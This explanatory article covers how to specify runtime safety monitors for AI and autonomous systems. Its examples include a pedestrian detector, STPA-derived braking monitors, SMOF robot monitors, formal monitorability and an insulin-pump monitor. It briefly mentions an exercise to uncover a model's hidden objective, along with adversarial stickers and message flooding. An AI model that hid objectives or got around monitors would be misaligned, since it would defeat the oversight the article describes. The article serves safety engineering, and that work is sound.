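# Monitoring requirements for AI systems: deciding what must be observed to keep them safe in operation

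## What does it mean to monitor an AI system for safety?

In safety monitoring, people or machines observe an AI system in use so that they can notice when it has become unsafe, or may soon, while there is still time to act. Monitoring is needed because developers judge safety before release, using predictions about how well the system will perform and where people will use it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, point out that some of these predictions are wrong from the first day, while others hold at release and fail later because the system or its surroundings change. A monitoring requirement is a written instruction meant to catch these wrong predictions. It states what somebody or something must observe, how often, which reading counts as a warning, and who must respond, how, and by when.

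The vocabulary comes mostly from safety engineering, and an example is the easiest way into it.

### A camera that detects pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a pedestrian detector for emergency braking, called SMIRK, together with its safety documentation. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever putting it in a real vehicle, but they describe it in enough detail to reason about. A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. A second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the system rejects the detection if it does not. If the detection passes this check, the car brakes at full power. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres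 in four seconds.

In a hypothetical example, an operator fits a detector of this kind to a fleet of driverless cars that also carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The detector's figures come from SMIRK.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to one method of searching for hazards, define a *hazard* as a system state that leads to a loss when the environment is at its worst. The Eclipse Foundation, which reprints their definition, stresses that a hazard belongs to the system and not to the environment. For example, the hazard is a car that drives on without having registered a person crossing the road, not the person. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for their detector, the missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", when the car brakes hard for something that is not a pedestrian. They rated the missed pedestrian as more severe but also as highly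 controllable, because the driver can still brake, a safeguard that a driverless car lacks.

A *safety requirement* describes a property or behaviour that the system must have to be safe, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*. For example, SMIRK's detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres and must process at least ten images a second.

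Such numbers mean little without a statement of the conditions they apply to, which the *operational design domain* (ODD) provides. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the standard definition of an ODD as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically design a driving automation system. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small, covering rural single-lane asphalt roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should detect when it is outside its ODD and then reach a safe state, so the ODD conditions also need to be monitored.

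Developers assemble all this into a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK's detector alone, in its minimal ODD, draws on 34 pieces of documentation.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer needed to check the detector's output. It is available in a simulator, which placed the pedestrian and recorded its position, but nobody supplies it on a real road. Much of the difficulty of monitoring AI arises because a detector that misses a pedestrian gives the same output as one facing an empty road.

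This is also why engineers need a separate word, *signal*, for a quantity or event that a monitor can read while the system is in service, such as the brightness of the image, the presence of lidar data, or the software version number. The number of pedestrians the fleet has missed becomes a signal only when the operator finds a way to establish who was there.

A *monitor* is any mechanism that observes the system in service and reports when a stated condition is met. A *trigger* is the reading at which the monitor calls for a response. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes runtime monitoring as checking a running system against specifications fixed in advance, which suggests software. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also include procedures by which people check and record events. This wider sense is more useful for safety. For example, if a garage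 replaces a car's camera with a different model, the change can invalidate the test results as thoroughly as a broken sensor can, and the car's software may not detect it.

### Testing, logging and uptime

Three familiar activities resemble monitoring closely enough that an organisation may believe it already does it.

Before release, developers test whether the detector meets its requirements on data they chose. The purpose of monitoring is to check whether the reasons for trusting those tests still hold. If every test image shows clear daylight, excellent results don't show how well the detector works at dusk, so an operator who starts an evening service is using it outside the tested conditions, even if the code hasn't changed. More testing before release would help with dusk, but not with a camera that drifts out of alignment two years later.

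Logging records what happened. If a car strikes a pedestrian, its data recorder lets investigators replay the camera images, find the software version and work out why the detector failed. But the record changes nothing on the road until someone reads it. A log becomes part of a monitor only when somebody attaches a trigger to it. The global rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 separately require continuous performance monitoring and a system that stores safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

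Companies already monitor their systems for uptime and commercial quality, but this monitoring can miss safety problems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes monitoring for consistent service from monitoring whether the system still works as intended. A detector can process ten images a second without interruption for a month and miss pedestrians throughout. Commercial measures can also improve while safety gets worse. Passengers dislike ghost braking, where the car brakes for something that isn't there, so a team that watches complaints may set the detector to require more certainty before it reports a pedestrian. That reduces complaints but probably makes the detector miss more pedestrians.

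However, the boundary is not fixed, because whether a measurement concerns safety depends more on what the safety case relies on than on the type of measurement. For example, SMIRK's safety documentation includes a performance requirement of ten images a second. A drop to six would look like a routine service problem on an engineer's dashboard, but it would undermine an assumption about how soon the car can react.

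### From milliseconds to months

Monitors for a single detector have to work on very different timescales. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's examples for an automated vehicle range from instant sensor faults to six-month-old maintenance records.

Some failures need a fast response, such as when the lidar stops sending data to the object-detection software. At 70 km/h the car covers almost two metres in a tenth of a second, so the check has to run on board and the response has to be automatic. Full braking on a busy road would create much the same danger as ghost braking. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, points out that stopping at once can itself be dangerous, and that protection on the machine must keep working when remote monitoring services fail. A driverless car that loses its lidar might instead slow down,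 rely on its remaining sensors and pull over.

Other failures show up only in data collected over time. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy give the example of tracking missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet, with a trigger at 10 per cent above the rate seen in testing. Detecting such a rise takes weeks. If testing found two misses per 1,000 miles, a car that drives 100 miles a day would miss one pedestrian every five days, which is too few to reveal a 10 per cent change. If misses occur independently, a count with an expected value of *N* typically varies by about √*N* through chance. For a 10 per cent rise to be twice that variation, 0.1*N* must equal 2√*N*, so *N* = 400. Four hundred expected misses correspond to 200,000 miles, or twenty days of driving for a fleet of a hundred such cars.

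Changes that reach the operator through people and paperwork are slower still. The same table lists incident reports from vehicle operators, notices that someone has modified the vehicle, a software version that nobody approved, and a camera last calibrated more than six months ago. A computer can read a version number instantly, but an organisation has to decide which versions are approved and keep that list current. The absence of reports is also ambiguous, a weakness that sensors don't share. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a lack of recorded harm may reflect light use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck. Three months without incident reports is weak evidence of safety unless the operator also knows how far the cars drove and how reliably staff report.

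Monitors that work at different speeds cannot replace one another. The fleet count is available far too late to help with the lidar fault, and the lidar check raises no alarm as long as data keep arriving, no matter how badly the detector interprets them.

### The parts of a monitoring requirement

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets out what each monitored condition should specify:

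- the assumption or constraint that the monitor watches;
- the signal used to assess it, and how often the signal is updated;
- the threshold or decision rule that shows the assumption no longer holds;
- the required response and its deadline;
- the authority responsible for confirming or resolving the event.

The list is a recommendation in a survey, and the survey does not test it. It does go further than the table of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, whose columns cover what to monitor, by what criterion and with what trigger; they discuss the response and the responsible organisation separately. Putting all five parts into one requirement makes a gap easy to see. For the imaginary fleet, a complete requirement might read:

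The safety case depends on the detector missing pedestrians no more often on the road than in testing. Every week, the operator calculates missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet over the previous four weeks. A pedestrian counts as missed if the lidar tracked them within 50 metres, a human reviewer confirms them from the recording, and the detector failed to report them in two or more of five consecutive images. If the rate exceeds the tested rate by more than 10 per cent, the operator limits all affected vehicles to 30 km/h within 24 hours and completes an investigation within 14 days. The operator's head of safety orders the limit and is the only person who may lift it.

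The 10 per cent trigger and the count per 1,000 miles come from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy. The other figures are illustrative, and a real operator would have to justify each one.

Unless an alarm is linked to the assumption it tests, investigators cannot tell which earlier conclusion may be wrong. A rise in missed detections could come from a weaker detector, streets unlike those in the test data, or a badly chosen trigger. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would have investigators start with the parts of the safety case that refer to the trigger.

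The instruction "monitor detection performance" is so vague that two engineers could follow it and report different results. SMIRK's own requirements allow a pedestrian to go undetected in one image out of five, so an engineer who counts every such image as a miss will report far more misses than one who applies the definition above. The update rate also matters. On the assumed figures, a hundred cars produce about twenty misses a day, and a daily reading would cross the 10 per cent trigger by chance on more than one day in four, so staff would soon learn to ignore it. Even the fully specified signal has a flaw, because misses per mile rise when the fleet moves to busier streets, even though the detector is no worse than before. The operator would still want to know, since the danger per mile has risen too, but retraining the detector might be the wrong remedy.

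Without a threshold, a slow decline can pass as normal because each week's figure looks much like the last. The team debates whether a figure is bad only after seeing it, when it already knows how disruptive it would be to act. The threshold can be set so that it is crossed before the system becomes unsafe. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set theirs within the safety requirement, which the detector had comfortably exceeded in testing. Applied to SMIRK, if tests had shown 4 per cent of pedestrians missed against the permitted 7, a threshold of a 10 per cent rise would be reached at 4.4 per cent. The operator would then have a reason to investigate while some margin remained.

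It is apparently common to have no planned response to an alarm. One participant in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues report said it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly. For the fleet, the response could range from a speed limit to withdrawal from certain roads to grounding every car. The operator may also conclude that the alarm does not matter, for instance because other sensors compensate for the weaker camera. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow such a rebuttal if someone documents it. This is reasonable, but the decision should have a deadline, because otherwise the cars can keep driving at full speed until the question is settled.

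The manufacturer may hold the test results, the fleet owner the vehicles and an independent garage the maintenance records, so each can see part of the problem and assume that another company is handling it. A named authority must therefore be responsible for imposing the speed limit. It should also be clear who may lift the limit, because pressure to return to normal service starts on the first day of the restriction, usually well before anyone has found the cause.

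## Why is it hard to say what must be observed?

The sample requirement for the fleet was fairly easy to write because a pedestrian detector has one job and its developers had already decided how often it may fail. Many teams start with much less settled. At the workshops behind the NIST report by Rao and colleagues, one participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

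NIST held three of these workshops in April and May 2025, for staff of US federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, including model developers, companies that deploy AI, independent evaluators and academics. Rao and colleagues also collected excerpts from 87 papers. They sorted the material by theme into six categories of monitoring, each with its own question. The examples in the last column illustrate the categories for the driverless fleet.

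| Category | Question | Example for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The rate of missed pedestrians |
| Operational | Does the infrastructure provide consistent service? | Images processed per second |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether remote staff understand the alarms they receive |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Stickers that fool the camera |
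| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Whether cars stay on the roads their licence covers |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people start avoiding streets that the cars use |

The complaint does not apply equally to all six categories. Participants seemed to worry more about how to measure functionality than about which quantities to monitor, but for compliance they seemed more worried about what to monitor. The report records opinions from notes taken by NIST staff, and nobody measured how often teams monitor the wrong thing or what harm follows. It focuses on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), although Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds of AI.

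### A detector that nobody specified

In ordinary software, somebody writes down what the program must do, and a monitor can check the program against that. For example, if a car must brake whenever it is less than four seconds from hitting a confirmed pedestrian, a monitor can recalculate the time to collision from the radar data and report any case where the car should have braked and did not.

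No such rule exists for recognising the pedestrian. The developers trained a neural network on labelled images until its output mostly matched the labels. Their limit on missed pedestrians applies to the detector's performance over a large set of images, so an engineer can't use it to work out which features of an image the detector relies on, or what would make it fail on the next one.

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people who deal with this problem. Eight worked for five companies, in telecommunications, car manufacturing, automated driving, industrial cameras and machine learning for small devices. The other two were academics who had worked in industry. Two researchers independently tagged relevant passages in the transcripts, which produced 117 statements about specifying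 training data and 77 about specifying monitors. A focus group of thirteen discussed the resulting themes, and two other team members then matched the statements to the themes. The team identified 17 challenges in six groups.

Five of the groups concern monitors. Practitioners cannot see inside their models or predict how they will fail. They lack metrics and limits for checks during operation, and guidelines for selecting data. Monitors take up scarce computing power, and existing safety standards don't suit learned components. The sixth group, an unclear operational design domain (ODD), came up only in connection with training data. But it must affect monitors too, because nobody can check whether a car has left its ODD if the ODD is vague.

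The lack of failure models is probably the main difficulty. In conventional software, engineers can trace how a fault in one component leads to a system failure, which shows them where to put a monitor. Four interviewees could only treat their model as a black box. One, who worked on automated driving, said that when the car behaves wrongly, his team cannot tell whether the error is in classification, planning or execution. Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics. A model's confidence score is an obvious candidate, but they did not know what score was high enough or how confidence related to correctness. Heyn and colleagues recommend establishing that relationship first.

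Ten interviews can show that these problems exist, but not how common they are. The companies' contacts also proposed the interview candidates, and three focus group members had themselves been interviewed.

In 2024 the team extended the study and gave an example of a monitor that can be traced back to a data requirement. If developers specify a minimum brightness for the images, a monitor can check the brightness during operation and raise an alarm when it falls below that limit. This works only if the data requirement is precise. One interviewee recalled an instruction to collect data under varying weather conditions and asked what that meant.

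The extension also linked the challenges to an architecture framework, a set of 52 connected descriptions of an AI system that cover matters such as its operating context, data and safety concept. Because the descriptions are connected, an engineer who adds night driving to the operating context would also have to check the descriptions of the training data and the monitors. However, the framework had no counterpart for two of the six groups of challenges, computing overhead and unsuitable standards. Five of six specialists surveyed agreed with the recommendation to tie the challenges to architecture decisions, and the sixth was neutral. Building and testing a prototype was outside the study's scope, so there is no evidence yet that the approach leads to better monitors.

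Adding more monitors does not safely solve the problem. The same automated driving engineer pointed out that a car has little computing power to spare and that the rate of correct detections falls when each detection has to pass a second check. SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images carries this risk, because the system will miss a real pedestrian if the check rejects a correct detection.

### Nobody on the road knows the right answer

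The fleet's operator uses lidar tracks and human reviewers as a substitute for ground truth, but these can miss pedestrians too. Suppose that on dry days the lidar tracks all of 100 pedestrians and the camera's detector misses four of them. In heavy rain, the lidar tracks only 80 of the 100, and the detector misses four of those 80 and ten of the 20 that the lidar lost. The reviewers count four misses in both cases, although the detector misses 14 pedestrians in the rain. Nobody reviews the other ten because nothing marks the recordings in which they appear.

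Rao and colleagues list missing ground truth among the main barriers to monitoring whether a system still works. Correct labels often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive. For a system that writes text, people may not agree on what a correct answer is.

Workshop participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Ghost braking shows up clearly in the brake logs and passengers complain about it, but when the system fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back in time, there is almost no trace. An operator who chooses signals from the available data will therefore tend to monitor ghost braking, the less severe hazard. The usual remedy is a proxy signal, but its value depends on how closely it follows the errors that matter, and somebody has to measure that.

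### The same output can be harmless or dangerous

If a car's pedestrian detector misses a person standing behind a railing, nothing happens, but if it misses someone stepping off the kerb 30 metres ahead, the car may kill them. The detector's output is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only this output can't distinguish the harmless error from the dangerous one. The monitor also needs the car's speed and path and the person's position and movement.

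A correct output can still be dangerous in some situations. For example, a car that brakes at full power for a real pedestrian may be hit by a lorry following close behind it. The monitoring requirement therefore has to cover signals from outside the AI component, and the team that built the component may not know which signals to include.

General-purpose systems make this harder because their developers don't know all the settings in which people will use them. For example, a chatbot that gives the standard adult dose of a painkiller may help a nurse with an adult patient but mislead the parent of a small child. One participant in the NIST workshops stressed the need to know who is actually using a system, such as children or doctors, because this changes the stakes. But operators intrude more on users' privacy as they learn more about them. Another participant complained that every use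 case has its own logic for generating metrics, which prevents companies from building a common monitoring platform. Such a platform could still count crashes and slow responses, but someone who knows the setting would have to define which answers are dangerous.

### Hazards missing from the list

Somebody has to think of a condition before a monitor can watch for it.

Suppose electric unicycles become popular in the fleet's city. A rider stands upright, so the detector classifies them as a pedestrian, and the image looks enough like the training data to pass SMIRK's second check. But the software that predicts where pedestrians will go is designed for people who walk. In two seconds, a person walking at 5 km/h covers about 3 metres, while a rider at 25 km/h covers about 14. The car therefore plans to pass behind the rider using a predicted position that is about 11 metres off. No monitor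 raises an alarm, because the miss rate stays low, the lidar works and the images resemble the training data.

A monitor that compares the measured speed of each "pedestrian" with the assumed maximum is simple to write once somebody has noticed the problem. The hard part was noticing that the design assumed anything about speed. General checks for unfamiliar inputs help with some surprises, but here the image was familiar and only the movement was new.

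Operators can also collect reports of incidents and near misses without deciding in advance what to look for. This is probably the best protection against hazards that nobody listed, though it has gaps. According to Rao and colleagues, one participant thought incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage. They also cite research on harms that are spread over thousands of people and may be too small to notice in any single case. No individual would report such a harm, so operators would have to look for it in combined data, which again requires some idea of what to look for.

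### The people who hold the data

A company can be responsible for a system's safety but lack access to the information needed to judge whether it is safe. The automated driving engineer in the study by Heyn and colleagues said of his model, "Why is it a black box? That's not our choice." A supplier had built the model and did not want to disclose all the details. More research on neural networks would not have removed this obstacle to a failure model, because it was contractual.

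Conversely, a supplier who knows the detector well may never see the roads on which the fleet uses it. Rao and colleagues describe developers, hosts and providers who each have only part of the information, which one participant called "information asymmetry in monitoring". They also cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. This is only one exercise, but it suggests that a skilled outside team can miss a problem it would have found with the data.

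Some of this secrecy has legitimate reasons. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Other companies have little incentive to report incidents. Heyn and colleagues advise companies to avoid restrictive protection of intellectual property, which would help the buyer but require the supplier to give up something of value. Of the team's six specialists, four agreed with this advice, one was neutral and one disagreed. It may be more realistic for the buyer to specify before signing which signals, test results and change notices it will need.

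### Safe and unsafe states that look identical

An operator cannot detect some errors even with every available signal. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) show this with small imaginary systems that run in steps. An observer sees a symbol at each step but never sees an error directly.

In one system, the observer sees *p* at every step as long as there is no error. If an error occurs, the observer still sees *p* at that step and the next, and then only *r*, so it learns of the error two steps after it happens. In another system, the observer sees *p* forever, whether or not an error has occurred.

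No monitor can work for the system that shows only *p*. A monitor turns a sequence of observations *o* into a verdict *f*(*o*). Suppose a faulty run *w* and a fault-free run *w*′ produce the same observations, so that *o*(*w*) = *o*(*w*′). Then *f*(*o*(*w*)) = *f*(*o*(*w*′)), so the monitor either raises an alarm in both runs, which is a false alarm in *w*′, or stays silent in both and misses the fault in *w*. The operator needs another signal, because no algorithm or faster computer can distinguish the two runs from identical observations.

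Bollig also proves the converse. If every faulty run can be distinguished from all fault-free runs within *D* steps of the error, then a monitor exists that detects every error within *D* steps and never raises a false alarm. In one of his examples, *r* always appears after an error, but the delay has no upper limit. The observer eventually learns of every error, but no fixed deadline is long enough for every run.

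In the fleet, a monitor that reads only the detector's output cannot distinguish a missed pedestrian from an empty road. Adding lidar lets the monitor tell them apart, unless rain or dirt blocks both the lidar and the detector's sensor. An engineer can test a proposed monitor by trying to describe a safe situation that would produce the same readings as the hazard. If such a situation exists, the monitor needs another signal, or the operator must accept false alarms or missed hazards.

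This test can show that a monitor is inadequate, but proving that one is adequate is harder, because engineers need a model of everything the system might do to rule out every identical pair. Bollig gives an efficient check for systems with a finite number of states, but nobody has a complete model of this kind for a neural network operating on public roads. In practice, readings from safe and unsafe states also tend to overlap rather than match exactly, so detection has to be judged by its error rates.

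### "Eventually" and "within two seconds"

The wording of a requirement can also make it impossible to monitor, even when every relevant event is visible. Suppose the operator promises that every alarm from a car will eventually be answered. An alarm that has gone unanswered for an hour, or even a year, does not break the promise, because the answer may still come. No one can confirm that the operator has kept the promise either, because the next alarm may go unanswered.

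Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, discusses almost the same example, a request that will eventually be answered. The paper belongs to runtime verification, the study of how to check a running system's behaviour against precisely stated properties. Bauer calls a property *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether it holds. "Every request is eventually answered" is not monitorable, because no finite record can prove or refute it.

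If the promise is instead "every alarm is answered within two seconds", the operator breaks it once two seconds pass without an answer, and nothing that happens later can undo that. A monitor with a clock and a record of alarms and answers can report the violation at once. It can show that there has been no violation so far, but it cannot prove that the operator will always keep the promise.

Researchers call the promise with the deadline a *safety property*, which is any statement that something bad never happens, whether or not the bad thing involves physical harm. A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens. Under the standard definitions, given in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), a finite record can prove that a safety property was violated, whereas any finite record can be extended to satisfy a liveness property.

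A property can be monitorable in the technical sense and still be useless for raising an alarm. One example, for a single fault, is "After a fault, the car eventually comes to a safe stop." This counts as monitorable because a monitor can confirm it once the car stops. But the monitor can never report a violation, because even a car that has been creeping along a motorway for three hours since the fault may still stop.

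Engineers might well write a requirement that staff will investigate anomalies, or that the company will retrain the model when necessary. Without a deadline, these only require the company to act eventually, so no record can show that it has failed to do so. Each requirement needs a time limit based on the hazard. A two-second limit is too long for a car travelling at 70 km/h towards a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, because the car covers 39 metres in that time. The same limit is far stricter than necessary for dealing with a camera that is a week overdue for calibration.

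## How does a hazard analysis yield monitoring requirements?

A deadline makes a requirement checkable, but engineers still have to decide what the requirement should be about. A hazard analysis helps them do this by starting with the harm they want to prevent and working backwards to something a monitor can read.

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) derives monitoring requirements from a hazard analysis of an emergency braking system. It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. STPA treats safety as a control problem, so the analyst asks which commands could be dangerous and in what circumstances, as well as which parts might break. This also covers accidents in which nothing breaks, such as when two controllers act on different information.

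### From losses to unsafe commands

The braking system combines radar and camera data to estimate the distance and relative speed of the most important object ahead, such as a car or a pedestrian. As the gap closes, a braking controller warns the driver, then brakes partially in two stages, and finally brakes fully. It also sends a status number to the speed controller, which operates the throttle. The number is 1 or 2 during partial braking, 3 during full braking and 0 otherwise.

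The analysis starts with *losses*, the outcomes that must not occur. Gautham and colleagues list death or injury in a collision, damage to the vehicle or other property, and loss of reputation. They then name the hazards that could lead to these losses, mainly an unsafe distance to the object ahead and an inappropriate speed. A hazard restated as an obligation is a *system constraint*: the car must always keep a safe distance from the most important object.

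An engineer can't build a monitor from that sentence alone, so the analyst next draws the *control structure*, a diagram of what commands what. Here the driver is at the top, the brake and throttle controllers are in the middle, and mechanical parts such as the brake pedal are at the bottom.

For each command in the diagram, the analyst considers four ways in which it could cause a hazard:

- the controller does not give the command;
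- the controller gives it when it should not;
- the command comes too early, too late or out of order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Each dangerous case is an *unsafe control action*. Gautham and colleagues give a partial list of 15, including braking too late, braking when nothing is near, and keeping the throttle on during emergency braking. Each entry includes a context, because braking that starts early enough on a dry road may start too late on snow.

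The analyst derives a *controller constraint* from each unsafe control action. For example, the controller must brake when an object is approaching and it detects an imminent collision. Designers normally build these constraints into the system, but a fault or an attack can cause violations in operation. The analyst has to work out how that could happen before deciding where to put a monitor.

### Three reasons why the throttle stays on

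Suppose the car brakes for an obstacle while the speed controller keeps the throttle on. The brakes come under extra strain and may fail, and the car may get too close to the obstacle. In STPA, a description of how this could happen is a *loss scenario*, and the reasons within it are *causal factors*. Gautham and colleagues identify three possible causal factors. For each one, they write a constraint on the component involved and turn it into a property that a monitor can check.

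| Cause | Property to check | Location of the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The speed controller's algorithm does not release the throttle during braking | If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle is released | Speed controller |
| The status message arrives late | The time between two successive messages is less than *T*_safe | Communication line between the controllers |
| The braking controller brakes but does not update the status | If deceleration exceeds *D*_safe, the status is not zero | Braking controller |

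The monitors at the two controllers are *functional monitors*, which check whether a component behaves as it should. The one on the communication line is a *network monitor*. Gautham and colleagues also describe *data monitors*, which check the readings from sensors and actuators.

The location matters most when the braking controller brakes but leaves the status at zero. The speed controller only has to release the throttle when the status is 1, 2 or 3, so it follows its rule by keeping the throttle on. The network monitor detects no fault either, because the messages arrive on time, even though the status in them is wrong. Only a monitor that compares the actual deceleration with the status can detect the contradiction.

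The analysis has now supplied the assumption to watch, the signals to read and the form of the rule. *T*_safe and *D*_safe still need values, and the three properties don't specify what the car should do when one of them fails, or by when.

### Testing the monitors with injected faults

Gautham and colleagues tested the monitors by inserting faults into a simulation. In one test, they corrupted the status signal in the braking controller, so the car braked and accelerated at the same time. After four seconds, the distance to the object ahead had fallen to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. The functional monitor at the braking controller detected the fault well before that. The network monitor and the functional monitor at the speed controller did not detect it.

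In another test, they simulated an attacker flooding the communication line with messages. This delayed the distance and speed data sent to the braking controller, which then calculated the time to collision too late. The network monitor detected the delay. A functional monitor at the braking controller also raised an alarm, but much later. It checks that the car is slowing down whenever the time to collision is shorter than the time needed to stop.

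These results are good evidence that a monitor's location matters, but much weaker evidence of how many hazards such monitors would catch on a real road. The injected faults came from the same loss scenarios as the monitors, so the tests mainly show that the monitors detect the faults they were built for. Gautham and colleagues do not report how often the monitors raise false alarms. They also used a simplified model of a braking system, and none of the monitored properties concerned a learned component.

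### Warning before the limit

An alarm that sounds only when a limit is broken may come too late to prevent harm. The Safety Monitoring Framework (*SMOF*; Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) therefore includes a safety margin and a response when it derives monitoring rules from a hazard analysis. The rules are for a monitor that can intervene on its own. SMOF relies on formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a model of the system can ever reach a forbidden state.

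Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, explain the method with a robot arm mounted on a moving platform. In their hazard analysis, the analyst goes through the steps of a task and applies guide words such as "no" or "later" to each. For example, if the robot presents its gripper later than expected, the user may have stopped paying attention and the gripper may hit them. The analyst then expresses hazards as *safety invariants*, which are conditions that must always hold. One invariant is that the arm must be folded when the platform moves faster than a speed *V*₀:

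(arm folded) or (*v* < *V*₀)

The model divides the platform's speed into three ranges: well below *V*₀, just below it, and at or above it. The arm is either folded or extended, so there are six possible states. Only one of them, high speed with an extended arm, violates the invariant. Three others are *warning states*, from which the robot could reach the forbidden state in a single step:

- the speed is just below *V*₀ and the arm is extended;
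- the speed is just below *V*₀ and the arm is folded;
- the speed is at or above *V*₀ and the arm is folded.

The monitor can brake the platform or lock a folded arm in place. If it braked in all three warning states, the robot would be safe, but it could never drive faster than *V*₀, even with its arm folded. Masson and colleagues therefore also require the rules to be *permissive*, meaning that the robot can still reach the states that are not forbidden. In the warning states, the monitor can brake if the arm is extended and lock the arm if it is folded. The robot can then drive fast with its arm folded and extend its arm at low speed, but it cannot drive fast with its arm extended.

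The team also applied the method to an industrial robot of this type. The hazard analysis produced 100 lines with a severity above zero, and the team derived 13 invariants.

The search often finds no acceptable rules because the general permissiveness requirement is so strict, according to *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, a summary by LAAS-CNRS, the French laboratory that developed SMOF. The laboratory has since added tools that diagnose the conflict between safety and permissiveness and suggest further interventions. It has used SMOF on a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

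Some hazards allow no margin because the variable involved, unlike a speed, has no intermediate values to pass through before a limit. A switch, for example, is either open or closed. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* gives the conditions under which a margin exists and proposes an alternative for cases where none does, using a robotic walking frame as its example.

SMOF gives a stronger guarantee than testing with a few injected faults, because it checks every state in the model. The guarantee still depends on the model being accurate. If the speed sensor reads too low or the brakes are worn, the real robot can reach a state that the model rules out.

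### Limits fitted to the patient

Engineers can calculate much of a robot's safety margin from its speed and brakes. The human body is less predictable, and a limit that is safe for one patient may be wrong for another.

An artificial pancreas measures the blood glucose of a person with diabetes, and its controller tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, designed a monitor that checks each command before the pump carries it out. They considered two hazards. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose until the patient has a seizure, loses consciousness or dies. Too little lets glucose rise, which can damage tissue and, in extreme cases, kill.

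Like STPA, their method looks for commands that are unsafe in a particular context. They described the context by the patient's blood glucose, the amount of insulin still active in the body, and whether each was rising or falling. They combined these conditions with the four possible commands (decrease, increase, stop or maintain the insulin) and picked out the combinations that could lead to a hazard. The result was 12 rules. One of them says that the controller must not decrease insulin when

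- glucose is above its target and rising, and
- active insulin is below a limit *β*₁ and falling.

Medical knowledge provides the form of this rule but not the value of *β*₁. To find it, Zhou and colleagues injected faults into simulated controllers and fitted the limit to the runs that ended in a hazard. Let *r* be the distance by which a hazardous reading falls inside the range that the rule treats as dangerous. If *r* is negative, the rule misses that reading. If *r* is large, the limit is looser than it needs to be and will cause false alarms. The algorithm minimises the average of

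*e*^(−*r*) + *r* − 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*r*)).

This expression is about 5.4 when *r* = −2 but only about 1.2 when *r* = 2, so the algorithm penalises a missed hazard much more than an equally large excess of caution.

The team tested the monitor on 20 simulated patients in two simulators. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise. The monitor's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed hazards and false alarms, was 0.97 in one simulator and 0.98 in the other. The same rules without fitted limits scored 0.84 and 0.87. On average, the monitor gave about two hours' warning, which is possible because insulin acts slowly.

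Zhou and colleagues then let four monitors intervene. All four stopped insulin if they predicted too much and gave a fixed maximum dose if they predicted too little.

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused by false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with fitted limits | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Prediction from a glucose model | 4.3% | 123 |

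The decision tree gave the earliest warnings, but it also caused the most new hazards. It raised many false alarms, and a maximum dose of insulin is dangerous for a patient who does not need it. Warning time alone is therefore not enough to choose a monitor.

The best monitor predicted nearly all the hazards but failed to prevent almost half the total. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the pump, which can add insulin but cannot remove it, so the system has no adequate response to some correct warnings. A hazard analysis should therefore also include a check of whether the system has any means of recovery from each condition proposed for monitoring.

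For the three patients whose results the team reports in detail, limits fitted to other patients missed 21 to 28 per cent of hazards, while limits fitted to the individual patient missed at most 2 per cent. This suggests that engineers should be careful about copying a limit from one system or group of users to another.

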